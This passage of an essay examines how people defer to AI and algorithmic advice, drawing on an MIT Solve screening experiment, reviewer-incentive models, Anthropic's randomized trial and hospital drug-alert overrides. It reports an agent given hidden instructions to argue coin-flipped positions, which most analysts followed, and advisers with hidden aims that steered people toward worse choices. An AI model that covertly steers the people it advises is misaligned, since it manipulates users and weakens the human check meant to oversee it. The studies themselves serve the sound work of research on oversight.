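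Each evaluator worked in two of three conditions, in random order. One condition showed no verdict, another showed GPT-4's verdict on each criterion, and the third showed the verdict and the rationale. In all three, including the one without a verdict, evaluators could open an AI-written summary of the proposal. A timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each proposal. Evaluators then passed or failed it and, if they failed it, named the criterion it didn't meet. The experiment produced 3,002 decisions.

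### What the rationale added to the verdict

Evaluators who had not seen GPT-4's verdict agreed with it 54% of the time. Agreement rose to 73% among those who saw the verdict and 75% among those who also saw the rationale. On average, the verdict accounted for nearly all of the increase. AI also made evaluators stricter. They passed 68% of proposals on their own, 62% with the verdict and 57% with both the verdict and the rationale.

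The team's later abstracts report the rise in agreement in different units. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), the conference version, reports that screeners with AI were "19% more likely" to agree with it. The working-paper abstract, reprinted on the blog Ethical Psychology (2025), gives "19 percentage points". Percentage points must be right, because a 19% increase on a base of 54% would bring agreement to only 64%, well short of the 73% and 75% in the first version. In relative terms, agreement rose by more than a third.

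The effect of the rationale depended on what GPT-4 had recommended and why. This table gives the share of decisions that went against its verdict, calculated from the regressions in the first version:

| GPT-4's verdict | Verdict not shown | Verdict only | Verdict and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 22.0% | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| Fail on an objective criterion | 40.7% | 17.8% | 21.1% |
| Fail on a subjective criterion | 76.3% | 56.0% | 44.5% |

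The rationale cut overrides of subjective fails by a further 11.5 points but made no detectable difference for passes or objective fails. The criteria evaluators named for failing a proposal also moved closer to GPT-4's, so they may have been repeating its reasons as their own.

Experts, who knew the competition well, responded to GPT-4's fail recommendations about as much as students did. When GPT-4 recommended a pass, however, its verdict and rationale together raised the students' pass rate by about 16 percentage points and the experts' by only 3.

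### Were the lost overrides good ones?

A fall in overrides is good if most of them were mistakes, so the researchers needed a way to tell which verdicts were right. In the first version, MIT Solve judges each rated six randomly chosen proposals out of the 48 for fit with the competition, innovativeness, feasibility and impact. The researchers averaged the ratings and checked whether the proposals that evaluators passed scored higher than those they failed.

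| Rating gap between passed and failed proposals | Verdict not shown | Verdict only | Verdict and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the competition | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Evaluators in both AI conditions did better than those working alone. The two AI groups differed much less from each other, and the rationale group was slightly ahead on feasibility. Lane and colleagues write that evaluators who saw only the verdict chose better proposals than those who also saw the rationale, but they report no direct test of that difference. The 2025 abstract is more cautious, stating that both conditions outperformed people alone and that rationales increased compliance without improving quality.

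A newer revision seems to contradict part of this. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes it as finding that verdicts alone improve decisions, "whereas narrative explanations do not". The finding may have changed because the researchers now judge decisions by a different standard. They use the judgments of four experts to class each decision as correct, wrongly passed or wrongly failed, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the revision by the technology firm Okoone. Evaluators who saw rationales made fewer wrong passes but substantially more wrong fails.

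The researchers call a person's correct rejection of the AI's verdict a "productive override", and they conclude that rationales suppress such overrides. Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, gives figures in the ESSEC Knowledge podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*. When GPT-4 had failed a proposal that experts rated highly, evaluators who saw only the verdict overrode it 80% of the time, compared with 40% for those who also saw the rationale.

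That drop is hard to reconcile with the averages unless it concerns very few proposals. Across all 28 proposals that GPT-4 failed, the rationale lowered overrides only from about 40% to 35%. If it had no effect on the proposals that deserved to fail, only about an eighth of the 28, or three or four proposals, can have been good. A result based on so few could depend on how persuasive GPT-4's rationales for them happened to be. If more of the proposals were good, the rationales must have made people override correct fails more often, which would contradict the report that people shown rationales wrongly passed fewer proposals.

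The expert ratings are also a questionable standard for judging overrides, because the experts rated how good the proposals were, while the evaluators had to decide whether they met five criteria. A brilliant idea without a prototype should fail under the rubric, but an override that passed it would count as productive. Still, MIT Solve has good reason to worry more about wrong fails than wrong passes at this stage, because outside judges will review the proposals that pass, while failed ones get no second look.

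### What the mouse clicks show

The conclusion in the first version was more hopeful. The researchers had recorded how often each evaluator, except the 20 staff members, clicked while working on a proposal, and they used clicks as a measure of engagement. They report that when GPT-4 failed a proposal on objective criteria, more engaged evaluators were more likely to override it, especially if they had seen the rationale. They infer from this that people can learn to question an AI's reasons, and they recommend using AI as a "sounding board".

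Their regression table does not support the claim about overrides. Evaluators who clicked more were stricter whether or not they saw AI advice. On the proposals that GPT-4 failed for objective reasons, a person who clicked about 2.7 times as often (one unit on the logarithmic scale in the table) was 39 percentage points less likely to pass the proposal if they had not seen a verdict. The figure was 22 points with the verdict and 11 with the rationale. The significant result is the difference between the 39 and the 11. So with the rationale, heavy clickers did not override GPT-4 more than light clickers did, and if anything they did so slightly less. (The researchers translate these coefficients into odds, but they closely match the effects in the paper's linear models, where they are changes in probability.)

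The table does show that heavy clickers with the rationale behaved more like heavy clickers without any AI. That could mean that engaged people are harder to sway, or that people who already doubted the verdict clicked around more, since the researchers did not assign anyone to click.

The two versions use the same 3,002 decisions, but the later version's emphasis is better supported. Random assignment determined who saw a rationale, so the rationale very probably caused the extra compliance on subjective fails. The claim that engagement caused overrides has no such support.

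### When a rationale is cheap to check

Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* presents the computer scientist Helena Vasconcelos's argument that an AI's explanation should help only when it is simpler than the task. She points to an earlier experiment in which people could check an AI's answer to a reading task by doing the task themselves or by working through the explanation. Both took about the same effort, so, unsurprisingly, they accepted the answer without checking it. Her team tested the idea with mazes, where a drawn path lets a person check a proposed exit without solving the maze. On hard mazes, people who saw such explanations followed wrong advice less often.

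This could explain why the rationale at MIT Solve mattered only for subjective criteria. If GPT-4 writes that a proposal has no prototype, an evaluator can look for one in the application. In the example of the village wells, the evaluator can check the claim "names nobody responsible for repairs" in the same way, and the council's letter refutes it. But to check a claim that a proposal is not good enough to deserve a reviewer's time, the evaluator has to judge the whole proposal, which is the task the rationale was meant to make easier.

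The results fit this account, but they would also fit others. Evaluators who saw only the verdict overrode just 18% of objective fails and 56% of subjective ones, so a rationale had far less room to reduce overrides of objective fails. The two groups of proposals also differed in quality, since people working alone passed 41% of the objective group and 76% of the subjective group. The labels are also rough, because GPT-4 had instructions to fail an application on the first criterion, which was labeled subjective, if it was not in English or contained only a few words, and anyone can check that at a glance.

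The argument about checking also leads to a stronger prediction, that rationales for objective criteria should help people override wrong verdicts while keeping right ones. This cannot be tested with the results in the first version, which do not separate right from wrong verdicts within each kind of criterion. Overrides of fail verdicts on objective criteria rose from 17.8% to 21.1%, which is in the predicted direction but could easily be due to chance.

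Time may matter as much as the type of criterion. Five rationales of 200 words each take about four minutes to read, but the timer allowed only two and a half minutes for the whole evaluation. Evaluators spent about as long on a proposal with rationales as without them, so any time they spent reading GPT-4's rationales presumably left less for the proposal. A rationale consisting of one quotation and a page number would be a fairer test of whether explanations make checking easier. The editable evidence in RobotReviewer is closer to that.

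Other experiments with fluent written rationales had results similar to MIT Solve's. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared AI predictions with and without LLM-written narratives of varying persuasiveness. People relied somewhat more on predictions that came with narratives, but their accuracy did not change substantially, however persuasive the narratives were. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people also overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations as without them.

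### Better tools and less careful reviewers

Even an easy check takes some effort, and reviewers may reasonably ask whether it is worth it. MIT Solve's evaluators received course credit or $15 to $20 for taking part, regardless of how carefully they made their decisions.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that reviewers put in less effort as tools improve. In his model, a recruiter can follow an AI's recommendation or make the effort to find out for certain whether a candidate is good. Say a correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter and the effort of checking subtracts 0.1. If the AI is right 85% of the time, checking adds 0.15, more than the effort subtracts, so the recruiter checks everyone and makes no mistakes. If it is right 95% of the time, checking adds only 0.05, so the recruiter follows the AI and gets 5% of decisions wrong. A perfect AI restores accuracy to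 100%. The recruiter is better off with each improvement, but an employer who cares only about accuracy is worse off when the AI goes from 85% to 95%.

Dell'Acqua says the assumption that checking brings certainty is unrealistic. If checking were only 90% reliable, the employer would gain from moving to a 95% tool. He argues that the tension between the tool's quality and the person's effort would remain even then.

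He then hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a software job that required mathematical skill. The résumés came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, which gave him an objective measure of each candidate's skill. Recruiters worked with a perfect AI, a good one, a weaker one or none, and he told them which kind they had. Those with a better AI judged candidates less accurately than those with a weaker one. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent more time on each résumé, followed its recommendations less automatically and got better at working with it.

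Inattention cannot be the whole explanation, because someone who accepted every recommendation from a perfect AI without paying attention would have got everything right. Dell'Acqua found that experienced recruiters, who drove the overall result, did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was very good. They apparently still trusted their own judgment, which helped them with a weak tool but hurt them with a strong one. This looks more like algorithm aversion than inattention.

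A researcher interviewed by MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, describes the same thing among fact-checkers, who sometimes overrode an AI even when it gave a 95% chance that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone. If people simply saved effort when a tool was reliable, they would have followed it.

Rewards for accuracy do change behaviour, though. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments in which 3,132 people could answer difficult questions or decline to. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. When they rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, participants asked for and followed the advice less, answered more accurately and declined more often. But they still declined far less often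 than people who had no AI.

### The price of diligent checking

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that paying reviewers to be careful gets more expensive for employers as tools improve. According to Knowledge at Wharton's summary, a reviewer whose tool rarely errs spends nearly all her effort confirming correct outputs, and the pay needed to keep her vigilant rises sharply.

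A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The foundation that pays for wells cannot see whether its reviewer reads an application, so it pays her a fee for each one where no mistake comes to light later. Reading an application properly takes effort she values at $2 and catches every error. If the tool is wrong in 10% of cases, a reviewer who approves everything unread still collects the fee 90% of the time. Reading raises her chance of being paid by only ten percentage points, so it is worth her while only if 10% of the fee is at least $2, which requires a fee of at least $20. If the tool is wrong in 1% of cases, the fee must be at least $200.

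In general, if *c* is the cost of reading and *e* the tool's error rate, the fee must be at least *c*/*e*. Suppose also that each uncaught error costs the foundation $1,000:

| Tool's error rate | Expected loss per application without checking | Fee needed for checking | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 | $20 | Pay for checking: $20 |
| 4% | $40 | $50 | Leave unchecked: $40 |
| 1% | $10 | $200 | Leave unchecked: $10 |

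When the error rate falls from 10% to 4%, the foundation's cost per application doubles from $20 to $40, so it would rather keep the worse tool. At 4%, careful review would still be well worthwhile if the foundation could observe it, because reading an application takes $2 worth of effort and prevents an expected loss of $40. The foundation gains from the improvement only when the tool becomes much better, and by then it no longer has a reviewer. Bastani and Cachon likewise expect some organisations to delay adopting better AI, choose a less reliable system or let the AI work alone.

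The result depends on how the foundation pays. It could instead offer a bonus for each error caught. At a 4% error rate the bonus would have to be $50, but the foundation would pay it on only 4% of applications, an average of $2 per application. However, the foundation would need to know which overrides were right. It would also have to penalise wrong ones, because a reviewer could otherwise collect every bonus by overriding every verdict without reading. The foundation could partly solve these problems by planting applications with known errors among the real ones and paying the reviewer for each planted error she catches.

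The model also assumes that reviewers check only when it is worth the effort. Many people are more conscientious. The volunteers who tried RobotReviewer seem to have checked its highlights with some care, although nothing in the study rewarded them for finding mistakes. But they rated only a few articles each, and a reviewer who has seen 500 correct verdicts in a row may check less carefully.

Bastani and Cachon recommend tools with predictable weaknesses over tools that are equally reliable everywhere. Suppose the tool in the example errs in 1% of cases, and all its errors fall in the tenth of applications that have long annexes. The error rate in that tenth is 10%, so a fee of $20 per application is enough to get the reviewer to read them. Averaged over all applications, checking costs $2 per application and saves $10. The foundation could then keep both the better tool and a careful reviewer,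 provided it knew where the errors were.

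## Analysts advised by an AI agent: whose reasons are recorded

Planted errors can test a reviewer only where a tool can be plainly wrong. Many professional choices have more than one defensible answer. To find out whether the foundation's wells improved villagers' health, an analyst has to decide which villages to compare and which illnesses to count, and two careful analysts may decide differently without either making a mistake. When an analyst accepts a tool's defensible recommendation, there is no error to catch, but researchers can still find out whether the choice came from the analyst or the tool.

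In October 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a randomized trial of how an AI agent affects analysts' judgment. The company's summary, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), describes the usual assumption that an agent writes the code and gives advice while the expert decides what matters. To test this assumption, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had, for their paper *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* Each analysed a dataset with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code in conversation with its user.

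### A coin flip in place of a right answer

The data came from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidises an advice service for its members, about 40% of whom have signed up. The board wants to offer the service to every farm if it raises productivity by around 3% to 4%, and to stop it otherwise, but has not defined productivity. The analysts had to deliver an estimate and a recommendation, which required four choices. Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold.

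| Choice | Options | Analysts who took the agent's side |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally, or larger producers count for more | 90% |
| Comparison | Changes before and after joining, or a direct comparison with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Farms covered | Only those that joined, or the full membership | 81% |

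The percentages come from 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of the trial.

For each analyst and each choice, a virtual coin flip set the option the agent would favour. A fifth coin flip did the same for the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to treat each chosen option as its own view, bring it up when the analysis reached that point, and argue for it as strongly as the data allowed. It was not to lie, invent data or hide unwelcome results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly went the other way. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, no participant suspected that the agent's position had been set in advance.

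The coin makes it possible to measure deference without knowing which option is better. If the analysts had ignored the agent, the same share would have chosen yield per hectare whether the agent favoured it or not. Write *a* for the share who choose an option when the agent favours it, and *b* for the share who choose it when the agent favours the alternative. The agent's influence is *a* − *b*. If the coin splits the analysts evenly, the share who end up on the agent's side is

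(*a* + 1 − *b*) / 2 = 1/2 + (*a* − *b*)/2

which is 50% when the agent has no influence and 100% when it decides everything.

### How far the analysts followed

Across the four choices, the analysts sided with the agent 86% of the time. By the formula, that is an influence of 72 percentage points, the figure Herdağdelen and colleagues report. 新智元 gives a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 83 points for this figure, equivalent to siding with the agent about 80% to 92% of the time.

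The 86% slightly overstates how often the agent changed a choice. If no analyst went against the agent out of contrariness, the agent's position determined 72 of every 100 choices. In the other 28, the analyst would have chosen the same option regardless, and in half of those (14) the coin flip gave the agent that same option.

The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which left room to pick whichever analysis looked best. It is hard to see how that could produce an effect of 72 points from coin flips, but the trial's smaller results deserve more caution.

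In 38 cases, the analyst favored one option before the agent gave its view. Analysts switched in 60% of cases when the agent then argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them, a reported difference of 53 points (p < 0.001). One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan. Claude Code wrote the code for the plan, then argued for a different option on two of the choices. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

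The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Of the analysts whose agent favoured extending the service, 54% recommended doing so, compared with 36% of those whose agent opposed it. The difference is four or five people, and the estimated effect of 17 points could be due to chance (p = 0.069). The agent may also have led some analysts to recommend a policy that their own estimate did not support, but the evidence for this is weaker (23 points, p = 0.110).

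By then, however, much of the recommendation was already settled. A coin flip had decided which position the agent took on each of the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, those positions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or stop the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. Because the positions were random, only the agent's influence or chance could explain the link. The sample is small, but the link is easy to explain, because the choices changed the estimate and the board's threshold determined which recommendation followed from it.

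This is a problem for any organisation that puts its human check at the end. A manager who reviewed only the recommendation would find that it followed from the estimate. In the well application, the verdict "does not meet the repair requirement" might depend on an earlier decision that a council's promise does not count as a repair plan. If the tool does not show that decision, a reviewer can check every later step and find nothing to override.

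### What a written rationale proves

After the task, the analysts answered a questionnaire about why they had chosen each option over the alternative, without being able to look back at their conversations with the agent. In their answers, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Just over half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The analysts still recalled most of their choices accurately. Those who had sided with the agent on all four choices were about as confident as those who had departed from it at least once, with average ratings of 71 and 73 on a scale from 0 to 100.

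None of this makes the analysts dishonest. An analyst asked why she measured yield per hectare should talk about farms, and where she first heard the argument is a different question. Some overlap with the agent's reasons is also to be expected, because there are only so many good reasons to prefer one measure to another. An analyst may have weighed the agent's argument and found it convincing. Herdağdelen and colleagues say their results do not show whether participants were persuaded or merely went along.

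The written answers do not settle the question either, because people misjudge what influenced them even when no AI is involved. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed both groups about equally. The students admitted this, while most of the estate agents denied it and pointed to the property's features and their professional judgment.

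Many organisations ask reviewers for a written rationale, partly to make them think about the case and partly to have evidence that they did. A rationale is useful evidence only if a reviewer who has not thought about the case would struggle to write it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the foundation's reviewers judge each application for themselves and the other half barely look. If 90% of the first group and 30% of the second write a sound rationale, a sound rationale raises the probability that its author judged independently from 50% to 75%. If the tool then displays its own well-argued reasons, so that 90% of the careless reviewers can also write a sound rationale, the probability stays at 50% and the rationale is no longer evidence of independent judgment.

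Asking reviewers to edit the tool's rationale probably makes this worse. The tool has already filled in the text, and a reviewer who changes a few phrases without checking the argument leaves the same record as one who checked it and found fault only with the phrasing. If the tool's designers train a new model on rationales that people have approved or rewritten, they may also mistake the old model's arguments for human confirmation of those arguments.

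A rationale is better evidence that the reviewer examined the case when it contains something the tool did not supply. In the well example, a reviewer could have copied "The budget ends with construction" from the tool's output, but one who cites the council's letter must have opened the annex. This test is unfair to a careful reviewer who agrees with the tool and has nothing to add. Her rationale would be more convincing if she wrote it before seeing the tool's.

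### Would an ordinary agent have the same influence?

The trial's agent was instructed to take a side, so it may have argued more forcefully than an ordinary agent would. The study also used a single task with synthetic data, and its participants knew the methods but not the subject. KIberblick reports that nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. More experienced analysts might not have done much better, since IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence. But with 50 participants, the trial could have missed a moderate difference.

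Ordinary agents do favor certain methods. When the researchers ran the agent without giving it a position, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Agents also differ from one another. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), Claude Code fitted about 55 statistical models per run with its default instructions, while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, fitted about 18. These experiments tested agents working by themselves, so they don't show how hard an agent would argue with a person who disagreed.

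In the trial, a coin flip sent different analysts in different directions, but an agent with a settled preference would send them all the same way. Herdağdelen and colleagues warn that teams using the same model could arrive at a false consensus. A second reviewer would then be a poor check on the first if both had taken advice from the same agent.

For now, this influence would not reach many researchers. Only 20% of the 1,260 social scientists surveyed in early 2026 for Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) used coding agents regularly. But methods advice was among the most common uses of AI in research, after coding and editing, so the influence does not come only from agents.

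### The case for following the agent

Three of the 50 analysts who used the agent (6%) made serious errors in their methods or code, compared with six of the 11 who completed the task without it (55%). The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. A gap in errors that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few people. But 新智元 reports that the 11 chose to work without AI, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

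Following the agent's advice on the four choices may also have been reasonable. Both options in each choice were defensible, so an analyst who took the agent's side did nothing wrong and had more time for other things. She was new to farm economics, the agent argued well and wrote competent code, and she had no way of knowing that a coin flip had determined its opinions.

This defence has two weaknesses. First, the comparison of errors shows the value of having an agent, but not the value of deferring to it. An agent that wrote equally good code and left the four choices to the analyst might have prevented just as many errors. Second, deference does this little harm only when the options are about equally good. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted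 an AI adviser about everyday decisions, each designed to have one best option. Advisers with a hidden aim of promoting a worse option shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called those advisers helpful.

The board has an interest too, because it is paying for an analyst's judgment about what productivity should mean for its members. If it gets the agent's preference under the analyst's name, it may want to know, even if the preference is sensible.

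### Asking first and arguing both sides

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for the user's view before giving their own, or make the best case for each option. They also want decision points to be visible during the work, and they advise organisations to settle which decisions need a person's own judgment and to set aside time for them. The trial varied only the side the agent took, so it tested none of these remedies, though some of its results are relevant to them.

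Asking analysts for their position before the agent gives its own is called commit-first review, which researchers have tested in medical diagnosis. In the analyst trial, the agent gave its opinion before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of the choices. Where the analyst had taken a position first, the agent's influence was 53 points, lower than the overall 72 but still large. Those analysts volunteered their views and may have been surer of them than the rest, so asking everyone might help less. In 39% of the choices, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many of them probably had no view yet and might guess if the agent insisted on one.

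Having the agent argue both sides addresses what the researchers see as the source of its influence, "making the case for only one option". The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, proposes a version that analysts can set up themselves, using a file of standing instructions that has the agent spell out each choice and the reasons for deciding otherwise. An agent might still write a better case for an option it strongly prefers, and a busy analyst can always ask which option it would pick.

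Researchers could use the coin flip to test this. They could keep the hidden positions, have a random half of the agents present both sides before giving an opinion, and measure how far the 72 points fall. They should also count serious errors, in case the remedy reduces the agent's benefits. The foundation could run a similar test on borderline applications by showing its reviewers randomly chosen verdicts. It would have to use old applications, because random verdicts on new ones could affect which villages get wells.

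## Drug safety alerts in hospitals: override reasons as data

Unlike the analysts in Anthropic's trial, who explained themselves in sentences, doctors who override a drug safety alert usually click a reason on a menu. Hospitals have stored these clicks for more than two decades. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) counted 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals in 31 months in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. A hospital with that many records should be able to identify bad alerts and careless doctors, provided the reasons doctors select are their actual reasons.

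### From order to override

When a doctor enters a prescription, the hospital's software checks it against the patient's record, including other drugs, allergies, age and test results. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that served 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. It had about 5,000 rules on interactions, in which one drug changes the effect of another. If an interaction was life-threatening, the doctor had to drop one of the drugs. If it was likely to cause serious injury, an alert interrupted the doctor, who could override it or cancel the order. Milder interactions produced a note that the doctor could ignore without clicking.

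To override the alert, she had to pick one of five reason codes, fixed menu options that explain the decision. She could promise to monitor the patient, promise to adjust the dose, state that the patient had already taken the two drugs together without trouble, state that no other drug would do, or choose "Other", which had a box for free text.

Drug safety software checks whether each order is safe as written, but override rates cover only the orders that trigger an alert. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, counted 39,286 alerts for 374,133 orders in a Seoul emergency department, or about one alert for every ten orders. The override rate there gives no information about dangerous orders that triggered no alert.

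### How often doctors override

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. Experts who reread cases judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, meaning the doctor had an acceptable reason to go ahead. For drug interaction alerts alone, that range was 0% to 95%.

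Later work has not narrowed these ranges. Doctors at the Saudi hospitals overrode 95.2% of alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers alerts about patients whose genes affect how they break down certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 882 of the 2,361 alerts (37%). The rate was 4% in emergency medicine and 57% in rheumatology.

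The share of problems that alerts intercept can vary widely even within one hospital. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a specialist hospital's system intercepted 96.9% of problems at its mandatory level, 54.2% at its warning level and 1.0% at its reminder level. The levels cover different problems, so the way alerts are displayed may not explain all of the difference. Still, downgrading an alert to a reminder probably has much the same effect as deleting it.

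### Careless doctors or poor alerts

If doctors override nine alerts in ten, they may be ignoring good warnings, or the warnings may not be worth reading. To find out which, a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse in a study by Park and colleagues reviewed the records behind 382 alerts and judged whether each alert suited the patient and whether the doctor responded correctly.

| | Response right | Response wrong | Could not tell |
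|---|---|---|---|
| Alert relevant (28) | Heeded: 13 | Ignored: 15 | 0 |
| Alert not relevant (354) | Ignored: 340 | Heeded: 8 | 6 |

The department's alerts were poor. Only 7.3% were relevant, and doctors were right in 340 of their 355 overrides (96%). But they also overrode more than half of the relevant alerts (15 of 28).

They may also be connected. A doctor who has to read about 14 alerts to find one that matters will learn to dismiss them, including the one that matters. Researchers call this alert fatigue. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of doctors at a Japanese university hospital. Of the 150 respondents who prescribed drugs, 81% thought there were too many alerts and 55% said they sometimes dismissed one without examining it, although 76% found alerts useful. Only a quarter of the invited doctors responded,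 and those annoyed by alerts may have been more likely to do so. The Seoul records can't show whether fatigue caused the 15 misses, because a doctor can also read an alert carefully and misjudge it.

The 7.3% figure probably makes the alerts look worse than they were. Park and colleagues chose the 20 alerts that doctors overrode frequently, expecting these to be less relevant, and left out drug interactions. Their reviewers also agreed only modestly with each other, with a kappa of 0.47 for the alerts and 0.28 for the responses.

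Their check of the log against patients' records found that it undercounted overrides, which is more worrying for anyone who uses such data. The log recorded 200 overrides and 182 acceptances for the 382 alerts. The patients' records showed 355 overrides, because doctors often withdrew an order and then entered the same one again within 48 hours. At least 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances were therefore overrides.

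Override logs can also understate an alert's effect. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines an alert that recommended blood pressure treatment for patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 59.6% of the time. Yet in the randomized trial of this alert, 49.9% of patients whose doctors saw it received care in line with the recommendation, compared with 34.6% of those whose doctors did not. Some doctors evidently followed the recommendation even though they had overridden the alert.

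### Rereading the charts

Interaction alerts warn doctors about dangerous pairs of drugs, such as sildenafil with nitroglycerin, which can make blood pressure fall sharply. Slight and colleagues reviewed 496 overrides of these alerts. An expert panel, judging mainly by the combination of drugs, found 158 (32%) inappropriate. A reviewer then checked the records of the other 338 cases and found that the doctor had done what the reason code implied in 214. If an override counts as appropriate only when the doctor also followed through, the share of appropriate overrides drops from 68% to 43%.

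*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined alerts about drugs and doses that are risky for patients with weak kidneys, in the same 36 practices over the same three years. Reviewers judged only 85 of 289 overrides (29%) appropriate. For each patient, they looked at six months of kidney function, searched the record for evidence of the doctor's stated reason, and checked whether the doctor had already tried another drug. Most of the overrides they approved involved a temporary dip in kidney function or a borderline result.

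The gap between 68% and 29% must come partly from the alerts, but it also comes from a difference in the question asked. Poly and colleagues list another study of outpatient prescribing from those three years, led by Nanji, a co-author of both papers. It found that 12% of overrides were appropriate for interaction alerts, and the same share for kidney-related alerts.

The choice of cases also affects the results. Slight and colleagues drew their sample from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so their result may not apply to a typical doctor. Cho and colleagues included only prescribers who had received more than 20 kidney alerts, and took two thirds of their sample from the 25 who overrode most. Within that sample, though, 28.4% of the heaviest overriders' overrides were appropriate, compared with 31.6% of the others'. Override rates would therefore have been little help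 to a manager trying to identify bad prescribers.

Alsaidan and colleagues judged 244 of 307 overrides appropriate (79%), but they sampled most types of alert about equally. Duplicate-drug alerts, which doctors overrode 3.4 million times, therefore had no more weight in that figure than alerts about newly recorded allergies, which they overrode 718 times. Weighting each type by how often doctors overrode it would raise the figure to about 87%. Both averages obscure the lower rates for allergy alerts, where only 43% of overrides for new allergies and 62% for older ones were judged appropriate.

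The same reviewers found that 246 of the 307 alerts had fired as designed. So in at least 183 cases the alert worked as designed and the doctor was still right to override it. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025) likewise found most alerts correct in content but many irrelevant to the patient. A supplier and a doctor could disagree in good faith about whether such an alert was an error.

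Chart reviewers give their opinion on whether an override was appropriate, but an inappropriate override does not always harm the patient. Only five of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review looked at adverse drug events.

### What the reason codes record

Doctors at the Saudi hospitals had to choose an option from a menu before they could override an alert. They chose "No Overridden Reason Selected" for 37.7% of overrides and "Physician Approved Override", which adds no information beyond the override itself, for another 43.4%. The other options let doctors record who had reviewed the alert or whose judgment the override reflected, but none described the patient. Doctors typed a comment for fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and 68% of those comments were meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

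A doctor who records no reason for an override may still have had one. In the Harvard-affiliated practices, doctors chose "Other" and left the box blank for 80 of the 496 overrides, and the reviewers found a likely reason in the patient's notes for 70 of those 80.

Longer menus of override reasons do not guarantee better data. In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues found 177 different reason codes across ten American sites. One site offered three codes and another offered 100. Many of the codes had nothing to do with drug interactions. Some let the clinician pass responsibility to another person, who often could not see the code.

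The most informative override reasons appear to be those that promise a later action, and Slight and colleagues checked whether doctors followed through. "Will monitor as recommended" was the most common reason, given for 218 of the 496 overrides. The panel had judged 121 of these appropriate, and for each one a reviewer looked for the relevant test within a set time, such as three days for methotrexate or two weeks for digoxin. Doctors had done the monitoring in 43 cases (36%). They followed through more often after choosing "Will adjust dose as recommended", in 21 of 35 cases (60%).

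The 36% could be too low if doctors monitored patients without recording it, for instance by asking about symptoms over the phone. It could also be too high for "will monitor" overrides in general, because the reviewer did not follow up the 97 that involved combinations the panel considered unsafe.

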